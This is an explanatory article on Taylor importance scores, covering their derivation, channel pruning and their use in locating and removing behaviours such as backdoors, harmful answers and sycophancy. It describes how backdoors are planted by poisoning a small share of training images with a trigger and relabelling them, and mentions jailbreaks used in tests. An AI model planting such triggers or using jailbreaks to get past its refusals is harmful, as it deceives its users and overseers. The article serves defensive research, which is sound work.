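# Taylor importance scores for pruning neural network channels and removing unwanted behaviour

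## Channels, pruning and what it means to locate a behaviour

A Taylor importance score estimates how much deleting one part of a neural network would change the network's error. It comes from the gradients that training already uses, so a computer can score every part at once instead of deleting the parts one by one. Engineers devised the score for pruning, which means cutting parts out of a network to make it smaller and faster. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023) traces pruning back to 1988. Researchers have since also used the score to look for the parts that produce one unwanted behaviour, such as a planted backdoor, harmful answers or sycophancy (deference to a user's false beliefs), and delete them. It is much less clear how reliable the score is for this purpose than for shrinking networks.

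### A small convolutional layer

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The calculation runs in stages called layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input.

A network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes might start with a convolutional layer, a kind common in image classifiers. The layer's input has three channels, one each for red, green and blue intensity. The layer has 16 filters, each with 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights, or one 3-by-3 kernel per input channel. The network slides each filter across the image. At each position, it multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products plus a constant called the bias. The resulting grid of numbers, called a feature map, has high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. The 16 feature maps become the input channels of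 the next layer.

For pruning, a channel is one such output together with the weights that compute it, that is, one filter and its feature map. He and Xiao (2023), in *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that "filter pruning" and "channel pruning" are two names for the same operation. According to *SPRUNN* (2026), removing a filter also eliminates the matching input channel of the following layer. If the following layer has 32 filters, deleting one of our 16 channels removes 27 weights and a bias from the current layer and 288 weights (32 kernels of nine weights each) from the next.

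The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. Image classifiers mostly use cross-entropy loss, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. With a gradient of 0.5, raising the weight by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. Training repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradients by running the network forward on some examples, then working back from the loss, layer by layer, to get every weight's gradient in one pass.

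The Taylor score needs only the weights and their gradients, so a single pass is enough to compute it. Measuring the true effect of removal means deleting each part in turn and running the network again each time. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies language models that are small by current standards, with roughly two to four billion weights, and each still has between 229,376 and 350,208 hidden units that one might want to test.

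Those models are transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. In the feed-forward block, the counterpart to a channel is a hidden unit. *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the common gated version, where two weight matrices widen the input into many hidden units and a third narrows them back down. Each hidden unit corresponds to a column in each widening matrix and a row in the narrowing one, and pruning the unit deletes all three. In the attention block, the counterpart is an attention head, which has its own query, key and value weights and a section of the matrix that combines the heads' outputs. Heads are far coarser than hidden units. The models in Li and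 Subramani's study have between 234 and 1,188 components, counting only heads and whole feed-forward blocks.

### Cutting channels, cutting weights, and setting things to zero

Structured pruning removes whole units such as channels or heads, while unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network. Cheng and colleagues define unstructured pruning as minimising the loss while leaving at most *k* weights non-zero. In structured pruning, the problem is instead to choose which units to keep in each layer.

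Pruning individual weights is more precise, so it usually allows deeper cuts before accuracy suffers. But it leaves zeros scattered through the weight matrices, and ordinary hardware takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Structured pruning, which removes whole groups of weights such as channels, leaves a narrower, regularly shaped network that runs faster on any machine, but it sometimes discards a useful weight along with its neighbours. Taylor scores can be used for both kinds of pruning. *Effective Model Pruning* (2025) lists them alongside simpler criteria such as the size of the weights and the scaling factors of normalisation layers. Several of the best-known language-model experiments on behaviour removal prune individual weights rather than channels, so their results apply to channels only by analogy.

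Setting a channel to zero also differs from removing it, because the network stays the same size even when the outputs are identical. A filter whose weights and bias are all zero produces a blank feature map, so the next layer computes what it would have computed without that filter. If the bias stays, the channel still emits a constant. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of work, has one function that overwrites the chosen parts with zeros, which leaves the parameter count and the amount of arithmetic unchanged, and a separate export function that physically removes the channels. Zeroing is enough for studying behaviour, but speeding up the network requires the removal step.

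The difference returns when training resumes, because gradient descent can push a zeroed weight away from zero. To keep a part removed, researchers have to hold its weights at zero. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) did this in its pruning experiments by fixing the gradients of the pruned heads' weight matrices at zero throughout retraining. Without such a precaution, a behaviour may come back only because the pruned weights have moved away from zero.

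Zero is also not a neutral value. If a channel normally outputs about 5, setting it to 0 is a large disturbance, because later layers are tuned to values near 5. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) lists three common substitutes in an ablation, the experimental removal of a component: zero, the component's average output, or its output on some other input. Switching between them made little difference in that work, and Li and Subramani's conclusions also held when they replaced zeros with averages. Still, the Taylor score specifically estimates the effect of setting a channel to zero.

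### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a network during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a yellow square stuck on a stop sign. The compromised classifier reads the plain sign correctly but reads the sign with the sticker as a speed limit. The attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the training images (the paper tests 1, 5 and 10 per cent) and changes their labels to a target class, so the network learns to associate the trigger with that class. Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because accuracy on clean images stays normal.

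The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. For classifiers, researchers leave out test images that already belong to the target class, since those would count as successes even if the trigger did nothing. Dunnett and colleagues use the attack success rate alongside clean accuracy and recovery accuracy, which is the share of triggered images that the network classifies correctly. A repair can reduce the attack success rate to zero but leave recovery accuracy low if the network now classifies the stop sign with the sticker as a different wrong sign.

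Backdoors make convenient test cases because the experimenter who planted one knows what the behaviour is and what triggers it. The idea of cutting out a behaviour also took hold early in research on backdoors. According to Dunnett and colleagues, the first work on backdoored image classifiers hypothesised that some components come to serve the main task and others the backdoor. If that is right, pruning could remove the backdoor components and spare the rest, but nothing in ordinary training forces such a clean division. A score aimed directly at the backdoor also needs triggered images, and in the setting that Dunnett and colleagues survey, the defender has only the network and a few clean images.

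### One score, two questions

An engineer compressing a network looks for channels to remove without making the network perform worse. The engineer computes the score on ordinary data, deletes the channels whose scores are closest to zero, and usually retrains the remaining network to recover lost accuracy.

A researcher who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know which channels produce that behaviour and little else. The researcher computes the loss on target data, meaning examples that show the behaviour. For a language model, this can be the loss on a harmful answer, which is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability. A part whose deletion would raise that loss supports the answer, so the researcher deletes from the top of the ranking rather than the bottom. Researchers usually also compute a second score on preservation data to identify parts they should keep because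 useful abilities depend on them. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) bases its pruning method on this pair of scores.

Success at compression is not evidence that a score can guide behaviour removal. Large networks have many nearly redundant channels, so confusing one with another does little harm in compression, and retraining repairs much of the damage. Behaviour removal requires that the few highest-ranked parts are the right ones, and that such parts exist at all. If a behaviour is spread thinly across the whole network, or uses the same channels as ordinary skills, pruning cannot remove it cleanly, however accurate the score's predictions are. A failed removal may therefore be due to the network rather than the score. Retraining after removal may also bring the behaviour back.

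### Four tests

A high score only predicts that removing a part of the network will change the behaviour. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) make this explicit. They use the score to select weights, then get their causal evidence by zeroing those weights and measuring what changes. Four measurements help show whether the high-scoring parts are responsible for the behaviour.

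1. Removing the parts reduces the behaviour on new examples.
2. Other abilities survive.
3. A matched random control does not have the same effect.
4. The behaviour does not return after further training.

Testing on new examples matters because a score computed on a few hundred prompts may pick out parts of the network tied to the wording of those prompts. Studies differ considerably in how new their test examples are. Orgad and colleagues selected weights using one collection of harmful requests and measured the effect on another, under eight kinds of jailbreak (a technique for getting a model past its refusals). Shapira and colleagues tested on held-out questions, then on an unseen dataset, and then on new phrasings and different styles of user pressure.

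Other abilities need checking because a network so damaged that it outputs gibberish also gives no harmful answers. For a backdoored classifier, measuring clean accuracy is most of this check. For language models, Orgad and colleagues ran 17 benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and code. General benchmarks can miss damage to abilities closely related to the targeted behaviour, so they also wrote a set of harmless questions about financial advice, a subject on which models learn to refuse some requests. Shapira and colleagues separately tested the ability to learn from the prompt, because a model that had lost it might also ignore users' false claims.

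Random controls are necessary because deleting any set of parts costs a network some capacity. Li and Subramani draw their control from outside the selected set, with the same number and types of component, and define

necessity = (accuracy after random removal − accuracy after targeted removal) ÷ accuracy of the intact network.

If a network scores 80 per cent intact, 76 after random removal and 40 after targeted removal, necessity is (76 − 40)/80, or 0.45. Orgad and colleagues also match the random weights to the targeted ones by size. They take the same number from each weight matrix, sort the targeted weights into 20 size bands, and draw the random weights from the same bands. Size matching is particularly important for a Taylor score, which favours large weights because it multiplies each weight by its gradient. Without matching, the damage could come from deleting large weights, whatever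 their role.

Even a well-matched control can be easy to beat. When the selected set is a tiny fraction of a large model, deleting a random set of that size does almost nothing, so nearly any sensible ranking would do better. For harder comparisons, Orgad and colleagues spared the top-ranked weights and deleted the next batch in the ranking, while Li and Subramani deleted the parts found for a different task, which shows whether a set is specific to one task or important for everything.

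Further training is the most severe of the four tests and the hardest to interpret. Mild versions continue training on harmless data, while severe ones train on the unwanted behaviour itself. Orgad and colleagues trained on 30 harmful examples and took the large recovery that followed as a sign that pruning had disrupted the production of harmful answers without erasing the knowledge behind them. But a network that never had a behaviour can also learn it, given enough examples, so the result should probably be judged by how little training the pruned network needs compared with a network that starts without the behaviour. A set of parts can also fail this test and pass the others, if the network depended on those parts when it was pruned but other parts could take over with training.

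### Needed parts and whole mechanisms

Passing all four tests shows that the parts are necessary for the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the standard definitions. A component is necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. One can test sufficiency by keeping a chosen set of components and zeroing everything else, or by copying a component's activity from a run that contains the relevant information into a run that lacks it, then checking whether the behaviour occurs.

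Orgad and colleagues claim that the selected weights are necessary for generating harmful text, but explicitly do not claim that they are sufficient. When the researchers kept only those weights and zeroed the rest, the model collapsed. This is unsurprising because writing a harmful paragraph also takes grammar, vocabulary and facts, and the preservation score steers the selection away from weights that support these. The researchers compare their method to lesion studies in neuroscience, where damage to one brain region removes one ability and leaves others intact.

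Removal tests can also miss channels that contribute to a behaviour. If two channels can each produce the behaviour alone, deleting either one changes nothing, and each looks irrelevant until someone deletes both.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set a stricter limit on such claims. They argue that an ablation that changes a model's behaviour supports a claim about that intervention on the prompts tested. It does not establish that the behaviour could have been interrupted only at the deleted parts, or that the effect will hold against an untested jailbreak.

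## Deriving the score from a Taylor expansion, and where the approximation fails

The Taylor score predicts the result of an ablation without running it, so the derivation starts from the exact result. Let L(w) be the loss as a function of one weight w, with the rest of the network fixed. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by

ΔL = L(0) − L(w).

A Taylor expansion estimates this change from what one can measure at the weight's current value. It approximates a function near a point from its slope there, then its curvature, then higher-order terms that matter less the shorter the step. Here the step is −w, from the current value to zero, so

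ΔL ≈ −g·w + ½·H·w²,

where g is the gradient and H is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes as w changes. The first-order term, −g·w, is the signed score. If w = 2 and g = −0.3, the score is 0.6, meaning that removal should raise the loss by 0.6.

Removing two weights together adds a cross term, because changing one weight can alter the other's gradient. The Hessian matrix contains all these curvatures, with each weight's own curvature on the diagonal and the cross terms elsewhere. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so pruning methods usually ignore most of it.

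For a whole channel, the expansion uses a gate, a multiplier on the channel's output that is set to 1. Removing the channel moves the gate from 1 to 0, a step of −1, so the signed score is minus the gate's gradient and the second-order term is half the gate's curvature.

### An example with two channels

Suppose a network's output is the sum of two channels with values 3 and 1, each multiplied by a gate set to 1. The target is 4.5 and the loss is half the squared error, so the output is 4 and the loss is 0.125. The gradient of the loss with respect to each gate is the error, −0.5, times the channel's value, which gives −1.5 and −0.5. Removing either channel means setting its gate to 0, which to first order should raise the loss by 1.5 for the first channel or 0.5 for the second.

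Removing the first channel leaves an output of 1, so the error is 3.5 and the loss is 6.125, a rise of 6. Removing the second gives a loss of 1.125, a rise of 1. The first-order score ranks the channels correctly but understates the first one's effect fourfold. The loss has curvatures of 3² = 9 and 1² = 1 in the two gates, and adding half of each to the first-order scores gives the true rises. This correction is exact only because the loss is quadratic in the gates.

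Removing both channels raises the loss by 10, although the separate effects add up to 7. The remaining 3 is the cross term, 3 × 1. Removing one channel leaves a larger error, so removing the other then raises the loss by more than it would alone.

Moving the target changes the first-order prediction a great deal and the second-order term not at all:

| Target | Channel removed | First-order prediction | Second-order term | True change in loss |
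| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 | first | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 4.5 | second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | first | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | second | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3.5 | first | −1.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 3.5 | second | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With a target of 4, the network's output is exactly right and every gradient is zero, yet removing the first channel raises the loss by 4.5. With a target of 3.5, the output is slightly too high, and the first-order score predicts that removing the first channel will lower the loss by 1.5, when it actually raises the loss by 3.

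### Which terms to keep

The gate and the first-order score date from 1988, when Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with the unit. They estimated this difference as minus the derivative of the error with respect to the unit's gate, taken at a gate value of 1. They assumed that this slope stays constant as the gate goes down to 0.

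They also saw that the score breaks down where the network already fits its data, so they trained with squared error but computed relevance with absolute error, whose slope does not shrink as the output nears the target. In one test network, one hidden unit handled a rule covering 15 of 16 input patterns and another handled the single exception. With absolute error, the two units' average scores were 1.49 and 0.17. With squared error, they were 0.029 and 0.033, which wrongly ranked the exception unit higher. The network learned the exception last, so the remaining error was largest on that pattern and dominated the squared-error score.

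*Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1990) instead drops the gradient term and keeps the curvature term, so the score for a weight is ½·H·w². This assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where g is zero, and that the loss is close to quadratic. It also ignores the cross terms, so the predicted increase in loss from deleting many weights is the sum of the increases predicted for each weight alone. Le Cun, Denker and Solla checked that sum on a network with 2,578 adjustable parameters that recognised handwritten digits. The predicted and actual losses agreed for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30 per cent of the parameters, after which the actual loss rose above the prediction. They attributed the gap to the cross terms, which matter more as deletions accumulate, and to the higher-order terms, which grow once the deletions reach larger weights.

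Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993), refused to ignore cross terms because these terms were large in every problem they had examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps the whole Hessian and adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion. Its score is w² ÷ (2·[H⁻¹]), where w is the weight and [H⁻¹] is its diagonal entry in the inverse of the Hessian. They tested it on a nine-weight network that had learned exclusive-or (the output is on when exactly one of two inputs is on). Optimal Brain Surgeon chose an unnecessary weight, whereas Optimal Brain Damage deleted a necessary one, and retraining did not repair the mistake. Optimal Brain Surgeon still assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss and ignores everything beyond second order.

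Adjusting the other weights also changes what the score measures. In the two-channel example with a target of 4, one can delete the first channel without increasing the loss by raising the second gate from 1 to 4. A score that allows for this adjustment gives the first channel almost no importance, although the current network depends on it heavily. Such a score is useful for compression, but misleading for someone who wants to know which channels currently produce a behaviour.

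In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) returned to the gradient, applying it to channel outputs. Their score is the absolute value of the product of gradient and activation. They dropped the second-order term mainly because it took a lot of computation, and argued that it tends to be small in networks with ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. They also treated channels as independent, though they acknowledged that channels depend on one another.

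Le Cun and colleagues discarded the gradient because it averages to zero at a minimum. The 2016 paper keeps it because the gradient is rarely zero on any single example. If gradient times activation is normally distributed around zero, its absolute value averages about 0.8 times its standard deviation. A channel that pushes the loss strongly up on some examples and down on others therefore gets a high score, provided the absolute value is taken before averaging.

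Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, moved the score to weights and gates and defined importance as the squared change in loss, which is (g·w)² to first order. By the chain rule, the gradient of a channel's gate equals the sum of g·w over the filter's weights and bias, so one gate gives the score of the whole channel. They also tried a second-order score that used only the diagonal of the Hessian. It performed comparably to the first-order score on small networks, and on large ones they used the first-order score, which takes less computation.

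### Squared scores and signed scores

In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues argued for squaring the score because some removals lower the loss. At a minimum with upward curvature in every direction, removing a part can only raise the loss. But training uses random batches from a limited dataset and can stop near a saddle point, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. A method that removes the lowest signed scores first then starts with the most negative ones, however large the predicted change. Molchanov and colleagues observed this with Optimal Brain Damage on an 18-layer image classifier. Its squared scores agreed well with measured importance, but pruning by the signed scores without retraining worked poorly.

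Squaring the score discards its sign, which is meant to show whether removing a channel would raise or lower the loss. The sign is unreliable because the slope at one point is a poor guide to the direction of a large change. In the two-channel example with a target of 3.5, pruning by the signed score would delete the first channel, even though removing it raises the loss. The squared scores are 2.25 and 0.25, the same as with a target of 4.5, and they rank the channels correctly.

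Squaring the score is safer for compression than for behaviour removal. A channel that promotes a harmful answer and one that suppresses it can have the same squared score, and deleting the suppressor makes the behaviour worse. Only a signed score distinguishes them, so behaviour removal has to rely on the sign even though the approximation sometimes gets the sign wrong.

### The link to Fisher information

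Squared gradients can also be used to estimate curvature through Fisher information, which measures how sharply a network's output probabilities change as a weight changes. For one weight, Fisher information is the average squared gradient of an output's log-probability, over outputs sampled from the network's own predictions.

Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning*, used this link to compute a version of the Optimal Brain Damage score from gradients alone:

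score = ½ · w² · (average of g² over examples).

The derivation applies to cross-entropy loss, −log Q, where Q is the network's probability for the correct output. The second derivative of this loss is the squared gradient of log Q minus Q″/Q, where Q″ is the second derivative of Q. If correct outputs occur with exactly the probabilities that the network predicts, averaging Q″/Q gives the sum of Q″ over all possible outputs. That sum is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so only the average squared gradient remains.

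For a gate, w is 1, so the score becomes half the average squared gradient. Molchanov and colleagues also connect their 2019 score to Fisher information. If the average gate gradient is zero at the end of training, the average squared gradient equals the gradient's variance, which they identify with the gate's Fisher information when the loss is a log-probability.

The condition that the network's probabilities match the data is a strong one, and the two-channel example shows what happens when it fails. Half the squared error is a log-probability loss for a network whose predictions have normally distributed noise with variance 1. Suppose two examples have the same channel values but targets of 3 and 5. The first gate's gradients are 3 and −3, so their average square is 9, which equals the curvature. The score is 4.5, exactly the increase in average loss from removing the channel. If the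 targets are 3.5 and 4.5 instead, the gradients shrink to 1.5 and −1.5 and the score falls to about 1.1, but removing the channel still raises the average loss by 4.5. The network now fits the data more closely than its assumed noise implies, so squared gradients understate the curvature. Both channels' scores shrink by the same factor here, which preserves the ranking. The ranking can change when the network fits some examples much better than others, as the rule-and-exception network showed.

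Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*, make the same distinction in general terms. Averaging over the network's own predictions gives the true Fisher information. Using the dataset's labels instead gives the "empirical Fisher", which matches the true one when the network fits perfectly but can otherwise be a poor measure of curvature. Theis and colleagues give a second derivation that avoids the matching condition. It measures how far pruning moves the network's output distribution from the original. This distance is zero before pruning and cannot be negative, so its gradient is zero there. The last step still replaces the network's own predictions with dataset labels, so the practical formula again uses the empirical Fisher.

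Training did not minimise the loss on the target data, such as a researcher's collection of harmful answers, so the average gradient on that data need not be zero. This weakens the Fisher interpretation but helps the signed score, because the first-order term now contains information that Optimal Brain Damage would discard.

### Removal is a large step

A Taylor expansion is accurate for small steps, and deleting a channel is usually a large step. One of Mozer and Smolensky's first tests had four inputs, of which only one mattered. Removing that input gave a relevance of 5.36, while the gradient estimate was 0.46. The estimate was more than ten times too small, but it still put that input far above the other three, so the score was useful for ranking.

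Berman and colleagues tested how much the size of the step matters by pruning individual weights from two small networks on two image datasets, without retraining. Ranking by Fisher information alone did worse than ranking by weight size in three of the four cases. Ranking by the square root of the Fisher information times the weight's size, recomputed after each round of pruning, beat both in all four. With half the weights removed from a small vision transformer (which reads images as patches), ranking by Fisher information alone kept 29 per cent of the original accuracy, while every version of the product kept more than 94 per cent. These results are consistent with Optimal Brain Damage, whose score, ½·H·w², already includes the size of the step and ranks weights in the same order as the product when Fisher information replaces H.

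The researchers also measured the curvature at several points on each weight's path to zero, which should correct for the large step. On that transformer, this took more than four days instead of 37 seconds and was no more accurate than recomputing the simple score after each round. Removing a whole channel is a much larger step than removing a single weight, however, so the correction could matter more for channels.

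### Gradients vanish where the network is confident

The gradients in the two-channel example are zero because the network fits the data perfectly, and they are nearly zero when a network has learned a behaviour thoroughly. Suppose a backdoored classifier chooses between two classes, and on triggered images one channel supplies the attacker's class with its entire lead of 7 points, measured as the difference between the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. The network then gives the attacker's class a probability of 99.9 per cent. Removing the channel lowers that probability to 50 per cent and raises the loss on the attacker's label by 0.69. The first-order score predicts a rise of 0.006, less than a hundredth of the true effect. Adding the second-order term raises the prediction only to 0.029, because the cross-entropy curve is almost flat at that point and bends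 more as the lead shrinks. A more effective backdoor, with a larger lead, would make both predictions even smaller.

One remedy is to compute the score from the lead itself. The lead falls in proportion to the gate, so the first-order prediction of 7 is exact. Mozer and Smolensky used absolute error for the same reason. The remedy fails when the flat part lies inside the network, between the channel and the output.

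*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a small example of such saturation, which also works with gates. Suppose the output is min(1, z₁ + z₂) and both gates are at 1. The sum is 2 and the output is capped at 1, so a small change to either gate leaves the output unchanged, and both gradients are zero.

### Channels can back each other up

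In this example, zero is also the exact effect of removing either channel alone. Setting z₁ to 0 leaves the sum at 1 and the output unchanged, and the same holds for z₂. But setting both to 0 ends the behaviour, so an engineer who deletes both channels because they score zero destroys the output. No improvement to the approximation can reveal this, because the scores are already exact for removing one channel at a time.

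Averaging the gradient along a path, a method called integrated gradients, can help, but only if the path changes both gates. Lowering z₁ alone keeps the sum at 1 or above, so the average gradient is still zero. Lowering both gates together from 1 to 0 takes the sum below the cap halfway along the path, so each gate gets an average gradient of ½, an equal share of the output. Shrikumar and colleagues note that integrated gradients deals with saturation but requires extra computation.

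Adding the channels' separate effects can also overstate their combined effect. If the output is max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1) and z₁ = z₂ = 1, removing either channel lowers the output from 1 to 0. The separate effects add up to 2, but removing both channels lowers the output by only 1.

Some parts of a language model act as backups for others. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might be expected to encourage redundancy. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to individual attention heads across ordinary training text, and found the compensation imperfect and noisy. Removing a head that has a backup may therefore have a reduced effect rather than none.

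*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how much can be missed by removing attention heads one at a time in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and when intact it favoured the correct name by a margin of 2.57. Removing the three main heads for this task lowered the margin by only 0.28. Removing those heads and their backups, eleven in all, lowered it by 1.30, whereas the sum of their separate effects was 0.67. For a random set of eleven heads, the separate effects roughly added up to the joint effect, so the gap reflects how these particular heads work together.

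Recomputing the scores after each deletion reveals some backup channels. In the min(1, z₁ + z₂) example, once the first channel is deleted, any reduction in the second lowers the output. Compression methods that prune a few channels at a time get this benefit automatically because they delete low-scoring channels first. A search for the parts behind a behaviour starts with high-scoring ones, so it would not normally delete the first channel, whose score is zero.

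The true effect of removing a part is itself an uncertain standard, because it can depend on what replaces that part. The choice of replacement made little difference in *Through the Looking Glass*. But *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compared setting neurons to zero with replacing their activity by values from other inputs, and the two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

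## Computing the score: combining weights, accumulating over batches and choosing channels

The Taylor expansion gives a score for one weight, or one gate, on one loss. A channel has dozens to thousands of weights, and each example in a dataset has its own loss, so scoring a channel requires choosing how to combine the weights and the examples. Removing channels also requires choosing which end of the ranking to delete. Papers make these choices differently but still call the result a Taylor score, and the differences can change which channels are removed.

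In their 2019 compression method, Molchanov and colleagues prune a network while it continues to train. With gates, the loop is:

```
repeat until the network is small enough:
    total[c] = 0 for every channel c
    for each of K batches:
        compute the average loss on the batch
        backpropagate to get the gradient of every gate
        total[c] = total[c] + (gate gradient of c)²
        take one training step
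    new[c] = total[c] / K
    running[c] = 0.9 × running[c] + 0.1 × new[c]
    delete the N channels with the lowest running[c]
```

### From weights to a channel

Three formulas are in common use for turning weights *w* and gradients *g* into a score for a channel:

- square of the sum: (Σ g·w)²
- sum of squares: Σ (g·w)²
- sum of absolute values: Σ |g·w|

Suppose a channel has weights 2 and −1, with gradients 0.5 and 1. The products g·w are 1 and −1. The square of their sum is 0, while the sum of their squares and the sum of their absolute values are both 2. To first order, deleting the first weight lowers the loss by 1 and deleting the second raises it by 1, so deleting both leaves it unchanged.

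Pruning a channel deletes all its weights together, so only the square of the summed weight-gradient products estimates the effect of removing it. The sum of absolute values is an upper limit on the size of the first-order change, and the two are equal only if no products cancel. The sum of squares also depends on how evenly the total is spread across the weights. Four products of 0.5 give a sum of squares of 1 and a single product of 2 gives 4, although the predicted effect of removal is the same.

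Some arguments still favour the formulas that ignore cancellation. Two large opposing products cancel exactly only in the first-order term, and removing weights is a large step, so higher-order terms may matter. Molchanov and colleagues found that the square of the sum agreed very poorly with measured importance when the set of weights was too large, which they attributed to average gradients approaching zero at the end of training. Fang, Ma and Wang (2023), in *Structural Pruning for Diffusion Models*, chose the sum of absolute values for image generators that run the same network many times, because even a small change in loss at one step can affect the final image. That concern supports caution but not this formula in particular, which adds up the effects of deleting each weight separately even though the weights are deleted together.

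Tests on language models also gave mixed results. *LLM-Pruner* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) compared taking the absolute value after summing g·w over a block of weights with taking it for each weight separately. The tests on LLaMA-7B measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Removing 20 per cent of the parameters without retraining raised perplexity from 12.6 to 22.3 with summing first and to 19.1 with the weight-by-weight version. The order reversed on ChatGLM-6B. With 10 per cent of the parameters removed, average accuracy on six tests was 46.2 per cent for summing first, 36.5 per cent for weight by weight and 45.2 per cent for random pruning.

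A gate's gradient equals the sum of g·w, which in the example is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Squaring the gradient therefore gives the square of the sum. The sum of squares and the sum of absolute values have to be computed from the individual weights and their gradients, because the gate's gradient gives only the total of the products.

In networks with batch normalisation, Molchanov and colleagues recommend placing the gate just after the batch normalisation layer, where it also captures the layer's learned scale and shift. The layer rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread before applying that scale and shift. During training, it computes the mean and spread from the current batch, so it undoes any small rescaling of its input. A gate just before the layer therefore has a gradient close to zero, however important the channel is. When Molchanov and colleagues put gates there, the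 scores' agreement with measured importance fell sharply for the channels feeding into that layer.

### Channels that must go together

Many networks have skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. The addition works channel by channel, so channel 5 of the input is added to channel 5 of the output. If channel 5 is deleted from only one of them, the input and output have different numbers of channels and the network no longer runs.

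*DepGraph* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) automates the search for such coupled channels. Its algorithm treats the input and output of each layer as separate points, and links two points if deleting a channel at one forces the same deletion at the other. One layer's output always links to the next layer's input, because they are the same numbers. Within a layer, input and output link only if the layer keeps its channels separate, as batch normalisation does. A convolution mixes its input channels, so its input and output are not linked. The algorithm finds the whole group by following links from any starting point until it reaches no new points.

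In a transformer, each attention head forms one such group, and so does each hidden unit of the feed-forward block. The largest groups come from the residual stream, the running sum to which every block adds its output. Deleting one feature of that sum requires deleting a slice of nearly every weight matrix in the model. When Ma and colleagues did this on LLaMA-7B, again removing 20 per cent of the parameters, perplexity rose to 74.6, compared with 19 to 22 when they removed heads and hidden units. They explain that the first and last layers matter most, and that deleting features of the residual stream always removes weights from both.

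Coupled weights also need a joint score. When Ma and colleagues pruned each weight matrix using only its own scores, perplexity was 68,378, compared with 19.1 for joint scoring, and retraining reduced it only to 13,307. They also compared ways of merging the scores within a group. Taking the maximum gave the lowest perplexity, while using only the last set of weights in the group gave the highest perplexity but slightly better accuracy on three question-answering tests. They chose the sum as a compromise.

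Adding signed products over a whole group can count the same removal twice. In a gated feed-forward block, for example, halving a hidden unit's weights in one of the two widening matrices halves the unit's output. Halving its weights in the narrowing matrix has the same effect on everything downstream, so Σ g·w is the same for both sets of weights. A single gate on the unit counts the effect once. For channels coupled by skip connections, an engineer can multiply every layer's contribution to the sum by one shared gate, whose gradient adds up all their effects.

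### Averaging before or after the absolute value

The two channels in the earlier network contribute 3 and 1, so its output is 4. If two examples have targets of 4.5 and 3.5, this output is too low for the first and too high for the second.

| | Channel worth 3 | Channel worth 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gate gradients on the two examples | −1.5 and +1.5 | −0.5 and +0.5 |
| Absolute value of the average | 0 | 0 |
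| Average of the absolute values | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the squares | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| True average rise in loss on removal | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Averaging before taking absolute values or squares gives the correct slope of the average loss, but that slope is zero here, so both channels look useless. Averaging the absolute values or squares instead measures how strongly a channel affects the loss on individual examples, whether it raises or lowers it. Both methods rank the channels correctly, although neither gives a good estimate of the 4.5. The squares are also linked to curvature through Fisher information.

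Work on language models uses both orders. Ma and colleagues compute one gradient for the loss on ten short passages together and then take the absolute value. Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before You Prune*, take the absolute value for each example and then average. They prune models that write out their reasoning before answering, and count only the loss on the text the model generates, not on the prompt.

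For signed scores, averaging −g·w over examples gives the same result as multiplying the average gradient by −w. Orgad and colleagues define the signed score example by example, but they compute it by averaging the loss over the whole dataset and taking the gradient of that average. A part that supports half the harmful answers and opposes the other half equally gets a score of zero, which is its net effect to first order.

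### What batch size changes

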